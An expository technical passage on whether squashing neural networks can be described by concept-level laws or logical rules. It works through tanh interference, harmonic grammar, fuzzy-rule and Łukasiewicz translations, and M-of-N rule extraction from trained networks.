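The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) illustrate the effect in a network where W is the identity, so that the network only applies tanh to each unit.

| Concepts before | Units before | Units after tanh | Concepts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.762, 0.762 | 0.762, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.964, 0 | 0.482, 0.482 |
| 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.716, 0.716 | 0.716, 0 |
| 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0997, 0.0997 | 0.0997, 0 |
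| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0 | 0.1974, 0 | 0.0987, 0.0987 |
| 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 0.999, 0.964 | 0.982, 0.018 |

When concept 1 is present alone at strength 1, its output strength is 0.762. Adding concept 2 at strength 1 reduces this to 0.482, although no weight connects the two concepts. This happens because their patterns share units. Together, the patterns push the input to one unit up to 2, where the tanh curve is nearly flat, and cancel in the other. A concept network with one tanh unit per concept and no connections between them would give 0.762 in both cases.

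The network can also reverse which of two states has more of a concept. The state (0.9, 0) starts with less of concept 1 than the state (1, 1) but ends with more of it, 0.716 against 0.482. Tanh preserves order within each unit, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the order of a concept's strength when the concept is spread over several units.

At low strengths the problem almost disappears. With concept 1 at 0.1, adding concept 2 at 0.1 lowers the result from 0.0997 to 0.0987, a drop of about 1%, compared with 37% at strength 1. For small values, tanh(x) is close to x − x³/3, which gives

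new c₁ ≈ c₁ − c₁³/3 − c₁c₂²

Only the last term involves concept 2, and it shrinks quickly as the values do.

*Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) traces the mismatch to functions that act element by element, rather than to nonlinearity itself, because the effect of such functions depends on the directions of the coordinate axes. If tanh were applied instead to the length of the whole state, leaving its direction unchanged, concept 1 at strength 1 would come out at 0.628 alone and 0.482 with concept 2 present. The concepts would still interact, since both add to the length. But because the two patterns are perpendicular and equally long, the law in concept coordinates would have the same form as the law for units, apart from a constant scale factor.

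### From a failed equivalence to "no symbolic description"

The derivation shows that a squashing network generally has no exact counterpart of the same form with one squashing unit per concept. It doesn't follow that the network has no symbolic description, which is a much broader claim.

For one thing, the concept-level function still exists. P is invertible, so the concept coordinates determine the unit values, the unit values determine the next state, and that state has concept coordinates of its own. In the tanh example the function even has a short formula. Write t for tanh(c₁) and u for tanh(c₂). The addition formula for tanh then gives

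new c₁ = t(1 − u²)/(1 − t²u²)

The strength of concept 1 is the strength it would have alone, multiplied by a damping factor between 0 and 1 that concept 2 introduces. This account is complete, formal and precise, and it is stated only in terms of concepts. It also explains the reversed order. For a fixed amount of concept 2, more of concept 1 before always means more of it afterwards, so the order can reverse only if the amount of concept 2 also differs.

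Squashing can also produce rules. When concept 1 has strength 3 and concept 2 has strength 1, they come out at 0.982 and 0.018, and swapping the strengths swaps the results. Over strongly positive values, the network comes close to the rule "the stronger concept wins", which no linear network could implement. The rule becomes unreliable near a tie, since strengths of 3 and 2.9 give 0.55 and 0.45. In this example, a simple account therefore works well when activity is weak and the units are nearly linear, or when activity is strong and they saturate, and it works worst in between. The units in the hand-built exclusive-or network from the first section are saturated.

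Spreading a concept over many units does not by itself make it interact with other concepts. Suppose concept 1 has the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and concept 2 has the pattern (0, 0, 1, 1). With tanh units and identity weights, each concept's strength c becomes tanh(c), whatever the other's strength. The interaction requires units that take part in both patterns, and Smolensky's subconceptual unit hypothesis assumes such sharing. How much trained networks share units among concepts has to be found by observation.

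Scale is a better argument for Smolensky's side. A formula for two concepts can be short, but the cubic term of tanh allows any three concepts that share a unit to interact. With 100 concepts, an approximation that stops at the cubic term may contain 171,700 different products of three strengths for each concept it predicts, compared with 100 weights in a linear network. Most of these products may be tiny, or they may follow a pattern that is easy to summarise. If neither is true, the exact concept-level law exists but is useless to a person, which fits Smolensky's claim that precise descriptions are generally not "tractable" at that level.

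Smolensky still expects the concept-level laws to resemble the unit-level ones. He points out that each unit adds up its inputs linearly before applying f, that the network's knowledge of a particular problem is in the weights, and that learning generally changes only the weights. These are reasons to expect some resemblance, but they don't establish how large the error is. The same weights gave an error of 1% at one strength and 37% at another, so any estimate has to account for the range in which the units operate.

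Concepts can also be part of a description without being coordinates. Smolensky describes a network that he built with Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton, with one unit for each of 40 features of rooms and weights computed from people's descriptions of rooms they imagined. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settled on a state that included a coffee cup but no fireplace. It had no unit for "bathroom" or "office", but typical bathrooms and offices corresponded to peaks of harmony, and near the bathroom peak the network's inferences were those one would expect about bathrooms. Smolensky considers such descriptions useful but informal, and perhaps only metaphorical.

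### Harmonic grammar

Legendre and colleagues built a formal account of this approximate kind for judgements of French sentences. They start with an imagined lower-level network that represents a sentence as a sum of patterns, each the tensor product of a filler and a role. They assume that processing ends in the state of greatest harmony, and they redescribe that harmony rather than derive laws for how the units change from moment to moment.

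For a network with activities a and weights w, harmony is the sum of the products aᵢwᵢⱼaⱼ over all pairs of units. If the state is a sum of constituent patterns, harmony expands into one term for each constituent and one for each pair of constituents. No term involves three constituents, because each product contains only two activities. This change of variables is exact, and it gives a second network with one unit per constituent or feature, whose states have the same harmony as the corresponding states of the first.

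Each term acts as a soft rule that lowers a sentence's harmony by a certain amount when the sentence violates it. The logistic function then converts the total harmony into a degree of acceptability. Because this function acts only once, on the total, it doesn't affect how the concepts interact, unlike the tanh in the example above.

The test case was French intransitive verbs, such as *fondre* (to melt) in "La glace est facile à faire fondre" ("Ice is easy to make melt"). Linguists divide these verbs into two classes, depending on whether the accompanying noun is underlyingly the verb's subject or, like ice here, its direct object. The class affects which sentence patterns the verb fits into. A standard symbolic account based on this division explains the acceptability judgements for roughly half of the verbs. Judgements for the rest also depend on meaning, such as whether the noun refers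 to something animate.

The concept-level network had units for the sentence pattern, the individual verb, and features of the verb and noun, and two hidden units for "subject" and "direct object". For each sentence, it settled on whichever of the two structures had higher harmony. The data covered 760 sentence types, built from 143 verbs and four sentence patterns. Training determined the strengths of the soft rules, and the trained network classified the acceptability of all but two sentence types correctly.

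This is good evidence that graded rules over linguistic concepts can be precise enough to make formal predictions where strict rules had struggled. The significance of the score depends partly on how many strengths the training could adjust. A separate number for every combination of verb and sentence pattern would have required 572 parameters for 760 judgements, so Legendre and colleagues let the sentence patterns refer only to general features of verbs. Each verb still had some adjustable preferences, and the score measures the fit to the same sentences that were used to set the strengths. They point out that the method becomes more demanding for structures with more roles, because the number of possible terms grows with the square of the number of fillers, while the number of possible structures grows with the number of fillers raised to the power of the number of roles.

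Harmonic grammar is weaker evidence about the insides of networks. Legendre and colleagues never fully specified the lower-level network or ran it. They fitted the concept-level strengths directly to the judgements, on the assumption that some set of patterns and weights underneath could produce them. They also avoided the difficulty with squashing units more than they solved it. The simple harmony formula suits units that end up at their maximum or minimum values. For logistic units that stop in between, a footnote adds the following penalty for each unit's activity a:

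a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

The penalty adds no new interactions between units, but it is not quadratic. In concept coordinates, it can therefore link three or more concepts that share a unit, so a sum over pairs of concepts is again an approximation.

### Similarity after squashing

A description may not need the concept-level laws to keep their form if the hidden layer keeps similar things close together. Moisl argues that it does in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*. To explain how a physical system's internal states can be about the world without an outside interpreter, Moisl proposes that the distances between those states mirror the distances between the things they represent.

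The argument concerns networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer, usually a smaller one. If all its units are linear, such a network performs a form of principal component analysis, which summarises data along the directions in which they vary most. Moisl infers that a linear network preserves the distances between inputs, then asks whether a logistic hidden layer does too. The test used 12-by-12-pixel pictures of the 26 letters. For every hidden layer size from 1 to 200, Moisl trained a network, measured the distances between all pairs of letters in the input and in the hidden layer, and correlated the two. The correlation rose quickly, stayed strong from about 25 hidden units on, and levelled off between 0.90 and 0.95. Random binary patterns gave maximum correlations of 0.90 to 0.98.

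Moisl requires distances to stay in proportion, and wrongly claims that every linear transformation achieves this. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten and leaving the second alone is linear, but it turns a distance of 1 along each axis into distances of 10 and 1. Principal component analysis preserves distances when it keeps all its components, because it then only rotates the data. A linear network trained to reproduce its input need not preserve them, because, as the change of coordinates shows, one can stretch its hidden layer in any direction and undo the stretch in the next set of weights without changing the output.

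The measurements support only the weaker claim that squashing need not scramble a layer's geometry. A correlation of 0.90 still leaves 19% of the variation in hidden distances unexplained, which is enough for many individual pairs to change their rank by distance. Random weights also roughly preserve distances if the hidden layer is large enough, so a comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the effect is due to learning. Moisl acknowledges that the experiments are not a proof and that networks with several hidden layers remain untested.

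Even if a network preserved the distances between its inputs, that would be limited evidence that its units represent concepts. Two letters are close in the input if their pictures share many pixels, whether or not they have anything else in common. A network that has to do more than copy its input often cannot preserve these distances. In the hand-built exclusive-or network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 1.41 apart, but both produce the hidden values 0.993 and 0.007. The hidden layer represents "exactly one input is on" by discarding the difference between these two inputs.

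## What order-preserving functions keep, and exact translations into rules

When several concepts share units, tanh can reverse which of two states has more of a concept. This cannot happen within a single unit, because the activation function f acts on only one number, the weighted sum. The logistic function and tanh are strictly increasing, so a larger sum always gives a larger output, which determines much of what one unit can compute. The logistic function also has an algebraic property that makes it possible to translate a whole hidden layer exactly into a set of rules.

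### A unit as a weighted vote

If a unit's activation function f is strictly increasing, it has an inverse, so "the output is above c" is the same condition as "the weighted sum plus the bias is above f⁻¹(c)". For the logistic function, the inverse is the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). An output above 0.5 therefore means a sum (including the bias) above 0, and an output above 0.9 means a sum above about 2.2. A step function with its threshold at f⁻¹(c) would give the same yes-or-no answer for every input.

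Order-preserving functions also keep the ranking of inputs, but not the distances between their sums. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to a logistic output, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01, so whether two inputs appear to interact can depend on whether one measures the output or its log-odds. ReLU preserves order only weakly, because it gives 0 for every negative sum and so loses the ranking among them. For any level of 0 or higher, though, the output still exceeds that level exactly when the sum exceeds a single threshold.

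If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the unit adds its bias to the weights of the inputs that are 1. With weights 2, 1 and 1 and a bias of −2.5, the sum is positive exactly when x₁ is 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1, which is the rule "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". A negative weight −w on x is equivalent to a positive weight w on "not x", because −wx equals w(1 − x) − w, and the constant −w can go into the bias.

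When N inputs have the same weight w and the bias is −w(M − ½), the unit is on if at least M inputs are on, which is called an M-of-N rule. The hidden units of the hand-built exclusive-or network implement a 1-of-2 rule and a 2-of-2 rule with w = 10. Duch (2004) points out in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons* that medical textbooks contain many such rules, for example a diagnosis that requires at least three of five symptoms. If a network starts from such a rule, training can adjust the weights so that high blood pressure, for example, counts for more than high cholesterol.

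Plain conjunctions express such votes very inefficiently. The rule "at least 6 of 11" needs 462 conjunctions, one for each set of six inputs. None is redundant, because when exactly six inputs are on, some conjunction must be true, and it must include all six or it would still be true after one of them was switched off. A majority of 21 inputs needs 352,716 conjunctions. Formulas that nest "and" and "or" can be much shorter. As with parity, the length of the list depends on the rule language, which is why some methods for trained networks look for M-of-N rules directly.

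An order-preserving function guarantees that a unit has a threshold rule, but the rule may be long. A vote with fifty different weights is as exact as an M-of-N rule, but nobody can keep it in mind.

### Which logical functions one unit can compute

In "The Logic of Activation Functions", a chapter in the first volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's collection, Ronald Williams calls a function uniformly monotonic if increasing each input either never lowers the output or never raises it, whatever the values of the other inputs. It makes sense to call an input excitatory or inhibitory without qualification only if the function has this property. A weaker property, monotonicity in context, requires each input to push the output in one direction while the other inputs stay fixed, but lets that direction depend on their values.

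Any unit that applies an order-preserving function to a weighted sum is uniformly monotonic, and the sign of each input's weight determines whether increasing that input can raise the output or lower it. Exclusive-or is not uniformly monotonic, because turning x₁ on raises the output when x₂ is off and lowers it when x₂ is on. The earlier proof that a step unit cannot compute exclusive-or therefore extends to every order-preserving function. Of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, such units can compute all except exclusive-or and its negation.

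With more inputs, uniform monotonicity is necessary but no longer sufficient. Williams gives the example "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", in which every input is excitatory. For a single unit to compute this function, w₁ + w₂ + b and w₃ + w₄ + b would have to be above the threshold, while w₁ + w₃ + b and w₂ + w₄ + b would have to be at or below it. But both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + 2b, which can't be both above twice the threshold and at or below it.

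Units that multiply their inputs do not have this limit. Williams proves that every logical function has exactly one counterpart that is linear in each input separately. For exclusive-or, this counterpart is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The effect of x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is positive when x₂ is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it, so the function is monotonic in context but not uniformly monotonic.

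The chapter also illustrates that functions can follow the same logical rule when the inputs are 0 or 1 but give different results in between. Three of its functions compute "and" for inputs of 0 or 1: the product x₁x₂, the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 with negative values replaced by 0. If both inputs are 0.5, they give 0.25, 0.5 and 0. An exact translation of a network with continuous values therefore has to specify which "and" function it uses.

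### What a second layer changes

An input can influence the output along several paths, each through a different hidden unit. A path's sign is the product of the signs of its weights. If all the paths from an input have the same sign, raising that input can only move the output in one direction, because every unit preserves order.

In the hand-built exclusive-or network, x₁ reaches the output through h₁ with two positive weights, and through h₂ with one positive and one negative weight. The first path dominates when x₂ is off and the second when x₂ is on, so the network isn't monotone even though each of its units is. Mixed signs can have this effect but don't always, since a weak negative path may never outweigh a strong positive one. A second layer also helps when all the signs agree. Two hidden units for "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄", connected to the output by positive weights, compute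 Williams's example.

For classification, only the hidden layers need translating, because the output unit's activation function causes no difficulty. If a network classifies an input as "yes" when its output exceeds 0.5, we can remove the final logistic function and compare the sum with 0 instead.

### The logistic function and fuzzy rules

*Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (Benítez, Castro and Requena, 1997) gives an exact translation into rules for networks with one logistic hidden layer. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

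The derivation treats the output of a logistic function as a degree of truth a, with odds a/(1 − a). Because the logistic function is the inverse of the log-odds, adding two inputs multiplies their odds. If a = logistic(x) and b = logistic(y), the odds for logistic(x + y) are therefore

ab/((1 − a)(1 − b))

Odds o correspond to the degree of truth o/(1 + o), which gives

logistic(x + y) = a∗b, where a∗b = ab/(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

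For example, 0.7∗0.8 = 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06) = 0.903. Two values above one half reinforce each other, as with "or", and two values below one half weaken each other, as with "and". Opposing values compensate, so 0.7∗0.3 = 0.5, and combining any value with 0.5 leaves it unchanged. *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks* (Mantas, Puche and Mantas, 2006) compares this to judging a car by its features. With a plain "and", one bad feature would be enough to reject the car, and with a plain "or", one good feature would be enough to accept it, whereas ∗ weighs the good features against the bad.

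Applied repeatedly, the identity splits a hidden unit into one condition for each input and one for the bias:

logistic(w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ + b) = logistic(w₁x₁)∗...∗logistic(wₙxₙ)∗logistic(b)

For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −4, a bias of 1, and inputs 1 and 0.5, its conditions have degrees 0.881, 0.119 and 0.731. The first two cancel, leaving 0.731, which is also the logistic of the total, 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

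One way to put each condition into words is to choose a level, such as 0.9, and find the input at which the condition reaches it. For the first input this happens at 2.2/2 = 1.1, so the condition becomes "x₁ is greater than about 1.1". For the second it becomes "x₂ is less than about −0.55". The unit then becomes the rule "if x₁ is greater than about 1.1 ∗ x₂ is less than about −0.55 ∗ the bias condition holds, then the output is v", where v is the unit's outgoing weight. The whole network is a set of such rules, one per hidden unit. Its output is the sum of the rules' conclusions, each multiplied by the degree to which that rule's conditions hold, plus any output bias.

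If both inputs in the example always lie between 0 and 1, the descriptions refer to values that never occur. To address this weakness, Castro, Mantas and Benítez extended the method in 2002 to produce conditions that fit the range of the inputs, which required a new operator. They also analysed the role of the biases and covered networks with more than one hidden layer.

Kolman and Margaliot (2005) give another exact translation in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?* They prove that a standard feedforward network is equivalent to a set of fuzzy rules, which they call the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. For example, a network might have two tanh hidden units with outgoing weights v₁ and v₂. Each unit's value equals p − (1 − p), where p is the logistic of twice its weighted sum, so p can be read as the degree to which the sum is "large" and 1 − p as the degree to which it is "small".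 The network's output is the average of v₁ + v₂, v₁ − v₂, −v₁ + v₂ and −v₁ − v₂, weighted respectively by p₁p₂, p₁(1 − p₂), (1 − p₁)p₂ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Each of these four terms corresponds to a rule, such as "if the first sum is large and the second is small, then the output is v₁ − v₂", where "and" means multiplication. The translation needs a rule for every combination of large and small sums, so a network with ten hidden units needs 1,024 rules.

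Mantas and colleagues need only one rule per class to describe a network that sorts inputs into two classes. They apply the identity for ∗ to the output instead of to the hidden units, so each rule has one condition per hidden unit, plus one for the bias. After scaling all inputs to the same length, they can phrase a condition as "the input is similar to this unit's weight vector". In their exclusive-or network, the rule for "yes" requires similarity to the second vector to outweigh similarity to the first. It also contains the condition "−0.5 is approximately larger than 0", which is the negative bias written as a condition.

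### A crisp rule with noisy input

Duch interprets the S-shaped curve as the probability that an uncertain measurement meets a threshold. A cinema admits people who are at least 16, but the cashier has to estimate their ages. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years, someone who looks 18 has a 0.841 probability of being old enough. As the estimated age rises, this probability follows the cumulative normal distribution, which is S-shaped. A suitably scaled logistic function gives 0.846 for the same person and stays within 1% of the normal curve everywhere. If the errors are instead uniform within a fixed range, the probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

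A logistic unit is therefore close to the crisp rule "the weighted sum is above the threshold", applied to uncertain inputs. Duch adds that with many inputs, the error in the sum tends to be bell-shaped even if the individual errors are not. In this reading, larger weights correspond to less noise. The hidden unit h₁ in the exclusive-or network represents the rule "x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5", with noise in the sum that has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Dividing all the weights and biases by ten raises the standard deviation to 1.7, which is more than the difference between an off input and an on input, so that network's four outputs almost merged.

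Duch concludes that networks with several layers are equivalent to crisp logical networks with uncertain input data. This is too strong if it means that input noise accounts for the values at every layer. Suppose that x₁ + x₂ is measured as 0.6, with noise distributed so that a logistic unit gives the exact probability that the true sum exceeds its threshold. The probability that the true sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5, as the exclusive-or rule requires, is then 0.73. The network outputs 0.91, because its output unit applies a second curve to the hidden values. One can attribute the difference to further noise between the layers, but nothing about the inputs determines how much. Training also sets the weights to reduce output errors, so the implied noise needn't match any real uncertainty in the measurements.

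### Whether exact rules explain anything

An exact translation may just restate the weights. The rules of Benítez and colleagues contain one condition for every connection between an input and a hidden unit, so a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units yields 78,400 conditions. Duch objects that rewriting a threshold rule as a conjunction with a special operator doesn't make it easier to understand. Mantas and colleagues themselves say that exact translation offers the "same comprehension, but with other words".

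Exactness alone is easy to achieve. Mantas and colleagues begin with two rules that, in effect, give the answer 1 if the network's final sum is positive and −1 otherwise. These rules match the network perfectly, but the researchers acknowledge that they do not make it more interpretable.

A single rule can also be misleading on its own, because all of Benítez and colleagues' rules apply at once, each to some degree, and their conclusions add up. If one rule ends in "then the output is −10", the actual output may be different, since another rule may contribute 12.

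Benítez and colleagues nevertheless argued that networks no longer need to be considered black boxes. The best argument for this is that the translation gives each part a definite meaning. A hidden unit is a rule, and its outgoing weight is the rule's conclusion. The sign of an incoming weight determines whether the condition is "greater" or "less", and the weight's size determines where the condition begins to hold and how sharply. Kolman and Margaliot use their equivalence both to extract knowledge from networks and to insert it into them, which would be impossible if the parts had no definite meaning.

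A uniqueness result strengthens this case. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) cites an earlier proof that if two tanh networks without redundant parts compute the same function for all real inputs, they differ only in the order of their units and in sign changes that cancel out. The two exclusive-or networks in the first section don't contradict this, because they agree only on four inputs. Data never cover all real inputs, so the result doesn't let anyone determine a network's units from its observed behaviour.

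A condition such as "x₁ is greater than about 1.1" has a fixed meaning, but a combination of such conditions may not correspond to a familiar category like "vowel" or "animate". The fuzzy translation establishes the weakest of the four claims in the first section, that some rule system has the same behaviour as the network. Its rules follow the network's structure, but the translation doesn't make them short.

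### Networks that are logical formulas

Some units need no translation, because they already compute a logical operation. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, allows all degrees of truth from 0 to 1 and defines

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

not x = 1 − x

The "and" is the third of Williams's versions. All three operations are weighted sums cut off at 0 and 1, and so is the output of a unit with the activation function min(1, max(0, x)). In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), Leandro builds on Castro and Trillas's result about when such a unit is a single operation. All its weights must be 1, −1 or 0, and a weight of −1 applies "not" to its input. If p weights are 1 and n are −1, a bias of 1 − p makes the unit an "and" of its inputs, and a bias of n makes it an "or".

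Biases between these two values are also meaningful. With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the unit computes 2-of-3 when its inputs are 0 or 1, and it matches the formula "((x₁ or x₂) and x₃) or (x₁ and x₂)" for all values in between. Such a formula always exists because, by McNaughton's theorem, Łukasiewicz formulas express exactly the continuous functions with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 that consist of linear pieces with whole-number coefficients.

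The difficulty is getting trained weights to settle on suitable values. Leandro compared three training methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. One method lets the weights move towards whole numbers by themselves. It succeeded in all ten runs on MONK-3, an artificial robot-classification task, six runs on a mushroom dataset and none on breast cancer data. The other two methods force the weights to whole numbers and always succeed, but they often reduce accuracy. No method averaged more than 67% accuracy on the mushroom dataset, where guessing would get 50%.

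Only one network in these experiments was exactly equivalent to a formula, "not (body shape or jacket colour)" for MONK-3, with an accuracy of 97.2%. The names stand for particular values, and the accuracy fits the reading "neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket". Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise in the data. But the published definition of MONK-3 also includes octagonal robots that have green jackets and hold swords, which the formula excludes. These make up 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%, which equals the network's entire error rate.

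A formula for predicting heart disease used only 5 of 22 features and was about 85% accurate on 61 test patients. It is hard to know how typical this is, because the paper also reports 60% accuracy, with no variation, across ten runs of the same training method on the same data.

Exact formulas also exist for networks trained without logic in mind. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces too, and the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals the cut-off function above. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm that extracts formulas from trained deep ReLU networks. With whole-number weights the formulas belong to Łukasiewicz logic, while other weights require additional operations. Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, cover ReLU networks whose weights are fractions and whose values can be any size.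 They scale the values down to between 0 and 1, and use a logic with a constant for every fraction in that range. These constants take the place of the weights and biases, so the objection to the fuzzy rules also applies to these formulas.

Logic does offer a practical advantage here, because it has rules for rewriting formulas. Unlike tanh networks, ReLU networks with very different structures can compute the same function. For instance, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) uses two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) uses only one, but they are equal for every x. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the logic's axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. Simplifying a formula can therefore lead to a simpler network with the same behaviour.

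### Activation functions that reverse direction

Because GELU and SiLU dip for negative sums, some output levels have two thresholds instead of one. SiLU reaches its minimum, about −0.28, at a sum of −1.28, and its output is above −0.2 if the sum is either above −0.54 or below −2.40. Levels from 0 upwards still have a single threshold, because SiLU is negative for all negative sums and increases for positive ones. GELU behaves similarly but has a shallower dip, of about −0.17.

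The limit on exclusive-or therefore no longer applies. A single SiLU unit with two weights of −1.28 and no bias outputs 0 when both inputs are off, −0.278 when one is on and −0.184 when both are on, so its output is below −0.23 only when exactly one input is on. Having the same sign on all paths also no longer guarantees that a network is monotone, because raising a positively weighted input can lower a unit's output.

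The identity for ∗ fails for GELU and SiLU, as it does for ReLU, because it requires the logistic function, not just any increasing function. The exact Łukasiewicz translations also fail because GELU and SiLU are curved, although a function with enough linear pieces can approximate either one closely over a limited range.

SiLU and GELU units multiply the weighted sum by a gate, and parts of the analysis still apply to that gate. The operation ∗ splits SiLU's logistic gate into conditions exactly as before. GELU's gate is exactly Duch's noisy threshold, the probability that the sum plus standard normal noise is positive. GELU's output therefore depends on both how likely the rule is to hold and how large the sum is.

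## Rules extracted from trained feedforward networks

An exact translation of a neural network into rules can be as long as the network itself. Since the late 1980s, researchers have therefore looked for shorter rule sets that approximate a trained network. Decompositional methods describe each hidden unit by rules over its inputs, then combine these rules layer by layer. Pedagogical methods fit rules to the network's outputs on many inputs, without examining its hidden units.

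Pedagogical rules connect inputs directly to outputs, so they give no information about the hidden layers. Two networks with different hidden units but identical outputs would yield the same rules. Craven and Shavlik point out in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* that their pedagogical method would also work on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new case with stored examples and has no hidden layer. Decompositional rules include hidden units, so they can support the claim that hidden states correspond to concepts, provided they describe those units correctly.

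### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity measures how often the rules agree with the network, while accuracy measures how often they give the correct answer. Size is usually the number of rules or the total number of conditions in them. It is a rough substitute for comprehensibility, which is hard to measure.

Accuracy puts limits on fidelity. The rules and the network can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and they must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ:

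fidelity ≥ network accuracy + rule accuracy − 100%

fidelity ≤ 100% − |network accuracy − rule accuracy|

If a network and the rules extracted from it are both 90% accurate on the same data, the rules' fidelity, meaning the share of cases where they agree with the network, is between 80% and 100%. Rules that someone wrote without seeing the network would also score at least 80% if they were 90% accurate, so a fidelity of 85% would be weak evidence that the extracted rules describe this particular network.

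### Reading M-of-N rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik (1993) wanted to correct rules that experts had written. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, they turned the rules into a network with a unit for each conclusion, large weights for its conditions and small weights elsewhere. They then trained the network on examples and extracted the corrected rules.

Their extraction method assumes that every hidden unit is almost fully on or off, so a connection carries either its whole weight or nothing. Earlier methods made the same assumption and searched for every set of connections whose weights together exceed the unit's threshold (the negative of its bias). Each set becomes an "and" rule, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of connections. Saito and Nakano limited each rule to four conditions and still obtained more than 400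 rules for a single output unit.

Towell and Shavlik looked for interchangeable connections instead. They illustrate the method with a unit that has seven incoming connections:

1. Cluster the connections by weight. This gives one group of three strong connections and another of four weak ones.
2. Replace each weight by its group's average, here 6.1 for the strong connections and 1.1 for the weak ones.
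3. Delete groups that never affect whether the unit is on. Suppose the threshold is 11. With one strong input on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, and with two it is at least 12.2. The weak group makes no difference, so the method deletes it. It also deletes groups that make no difference on any training example.
4. Retrain the biases on the training examples while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on.
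5. Write the rule and simplify it. Here the unit is on if at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs are on.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks. One was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell starts to copy a gene, from 57 consecutive DNA letters. The other was to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, from 60 letters. On the training examples, the extracted rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for boundaries. An algorithm of the older kind extracted 322 rules that agreed 87% of the time for promoters, and 364 rules that agreed 86% of the time for boundaries.

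The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from one promoter network with about 3,000 connections. The rules require a promoter to match at two particular regions of the DNA. The experts' rules had also required a certain twist in the molecule, but the trained network did not use this condition. Five of the nine rules still compared a weighted sum with a threshold, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

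The high fidelity comes mostly from cases that the network classified correctly. Where the network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for boundaries. In experiments with two artificial tasks from the same family as MONK-3, the rules usually needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every case correctly. Extraction removed small stray weights that had caused some of the network's errors, which made the rules more accurate on the task but less faithful to the network.

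The names of the hidden units also need careful interpretation, because they came from the experts' rules and the method assumes that training doesn't change what the units mean. Towell and Shavlik found that it usually didn't, but they warn that training may change a unit's meaning if the network lacks a concept that the task requires. Their results are evidence that concepts built into a network can survive training, but they don't show that training produces such concepts by itself.

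### What rounding to true or false loses

The exclusive-or network from the first section shows how rounding can go wrong. If we divide every weight and bias by ten, its hidden values are no longer close to 0 or 1.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ and h₂ rounded | Actual output | Output from rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0, 0 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0, 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1, 0 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
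| 1, 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1, 0 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1, 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

A method that rounds each hidden unit's output to 0 or 1 would extract the rule "x₁ or x₂, but not both". But the network's outputs are all below 0.5, so it classifies all four inputs as "no", and the rule's fidelity is 50%. Each unit's rule is correct when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1. The error arises because the output unit receives 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 0.

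More generally, if input i differs from its rounded value by δᵢ, rounding can change a unit's weighted sum by up to |w₁|δ₁ + |w₂|δ₂ + ... The unit's rule is safe if the rounded sum is further than this from the threshold. Near saturation the differences are tiny, which is why layer-by-layer extraction worked best there. But the larger the weights, the closer the inputs must be to 0 or 1. In the 2-of-3 example, two strong inputs at 0.9 and nothing else give a weighted sum of 10.98, just below the threshold of 11, although the rule counts both inputs as on.

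Towell and Shavlik reduced this problem by making the logistic curve at least five times steeper while they retrained the biases. The units then act more like on/off switches, but the extracted rules describe the altered network. For example, making the curve ten times steeper in the network above would restore the original exclusive-or network, which gives different answers.

### More than two levels

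Setiono and Liu kept more of the hidden units' intermediate values. The algorithm in their *Symbolic representation of neural networks* (1996) trains a network and prunes the connections it doesn't need. It then clusters the values that each hidden unit takes on the training examples, replaces each value with its cluster's value, and checks that the network is still accurate. It writes one set of rules that derive the output from the cluster values and another that derive the cluster values from the inputs, then merges the two sets.

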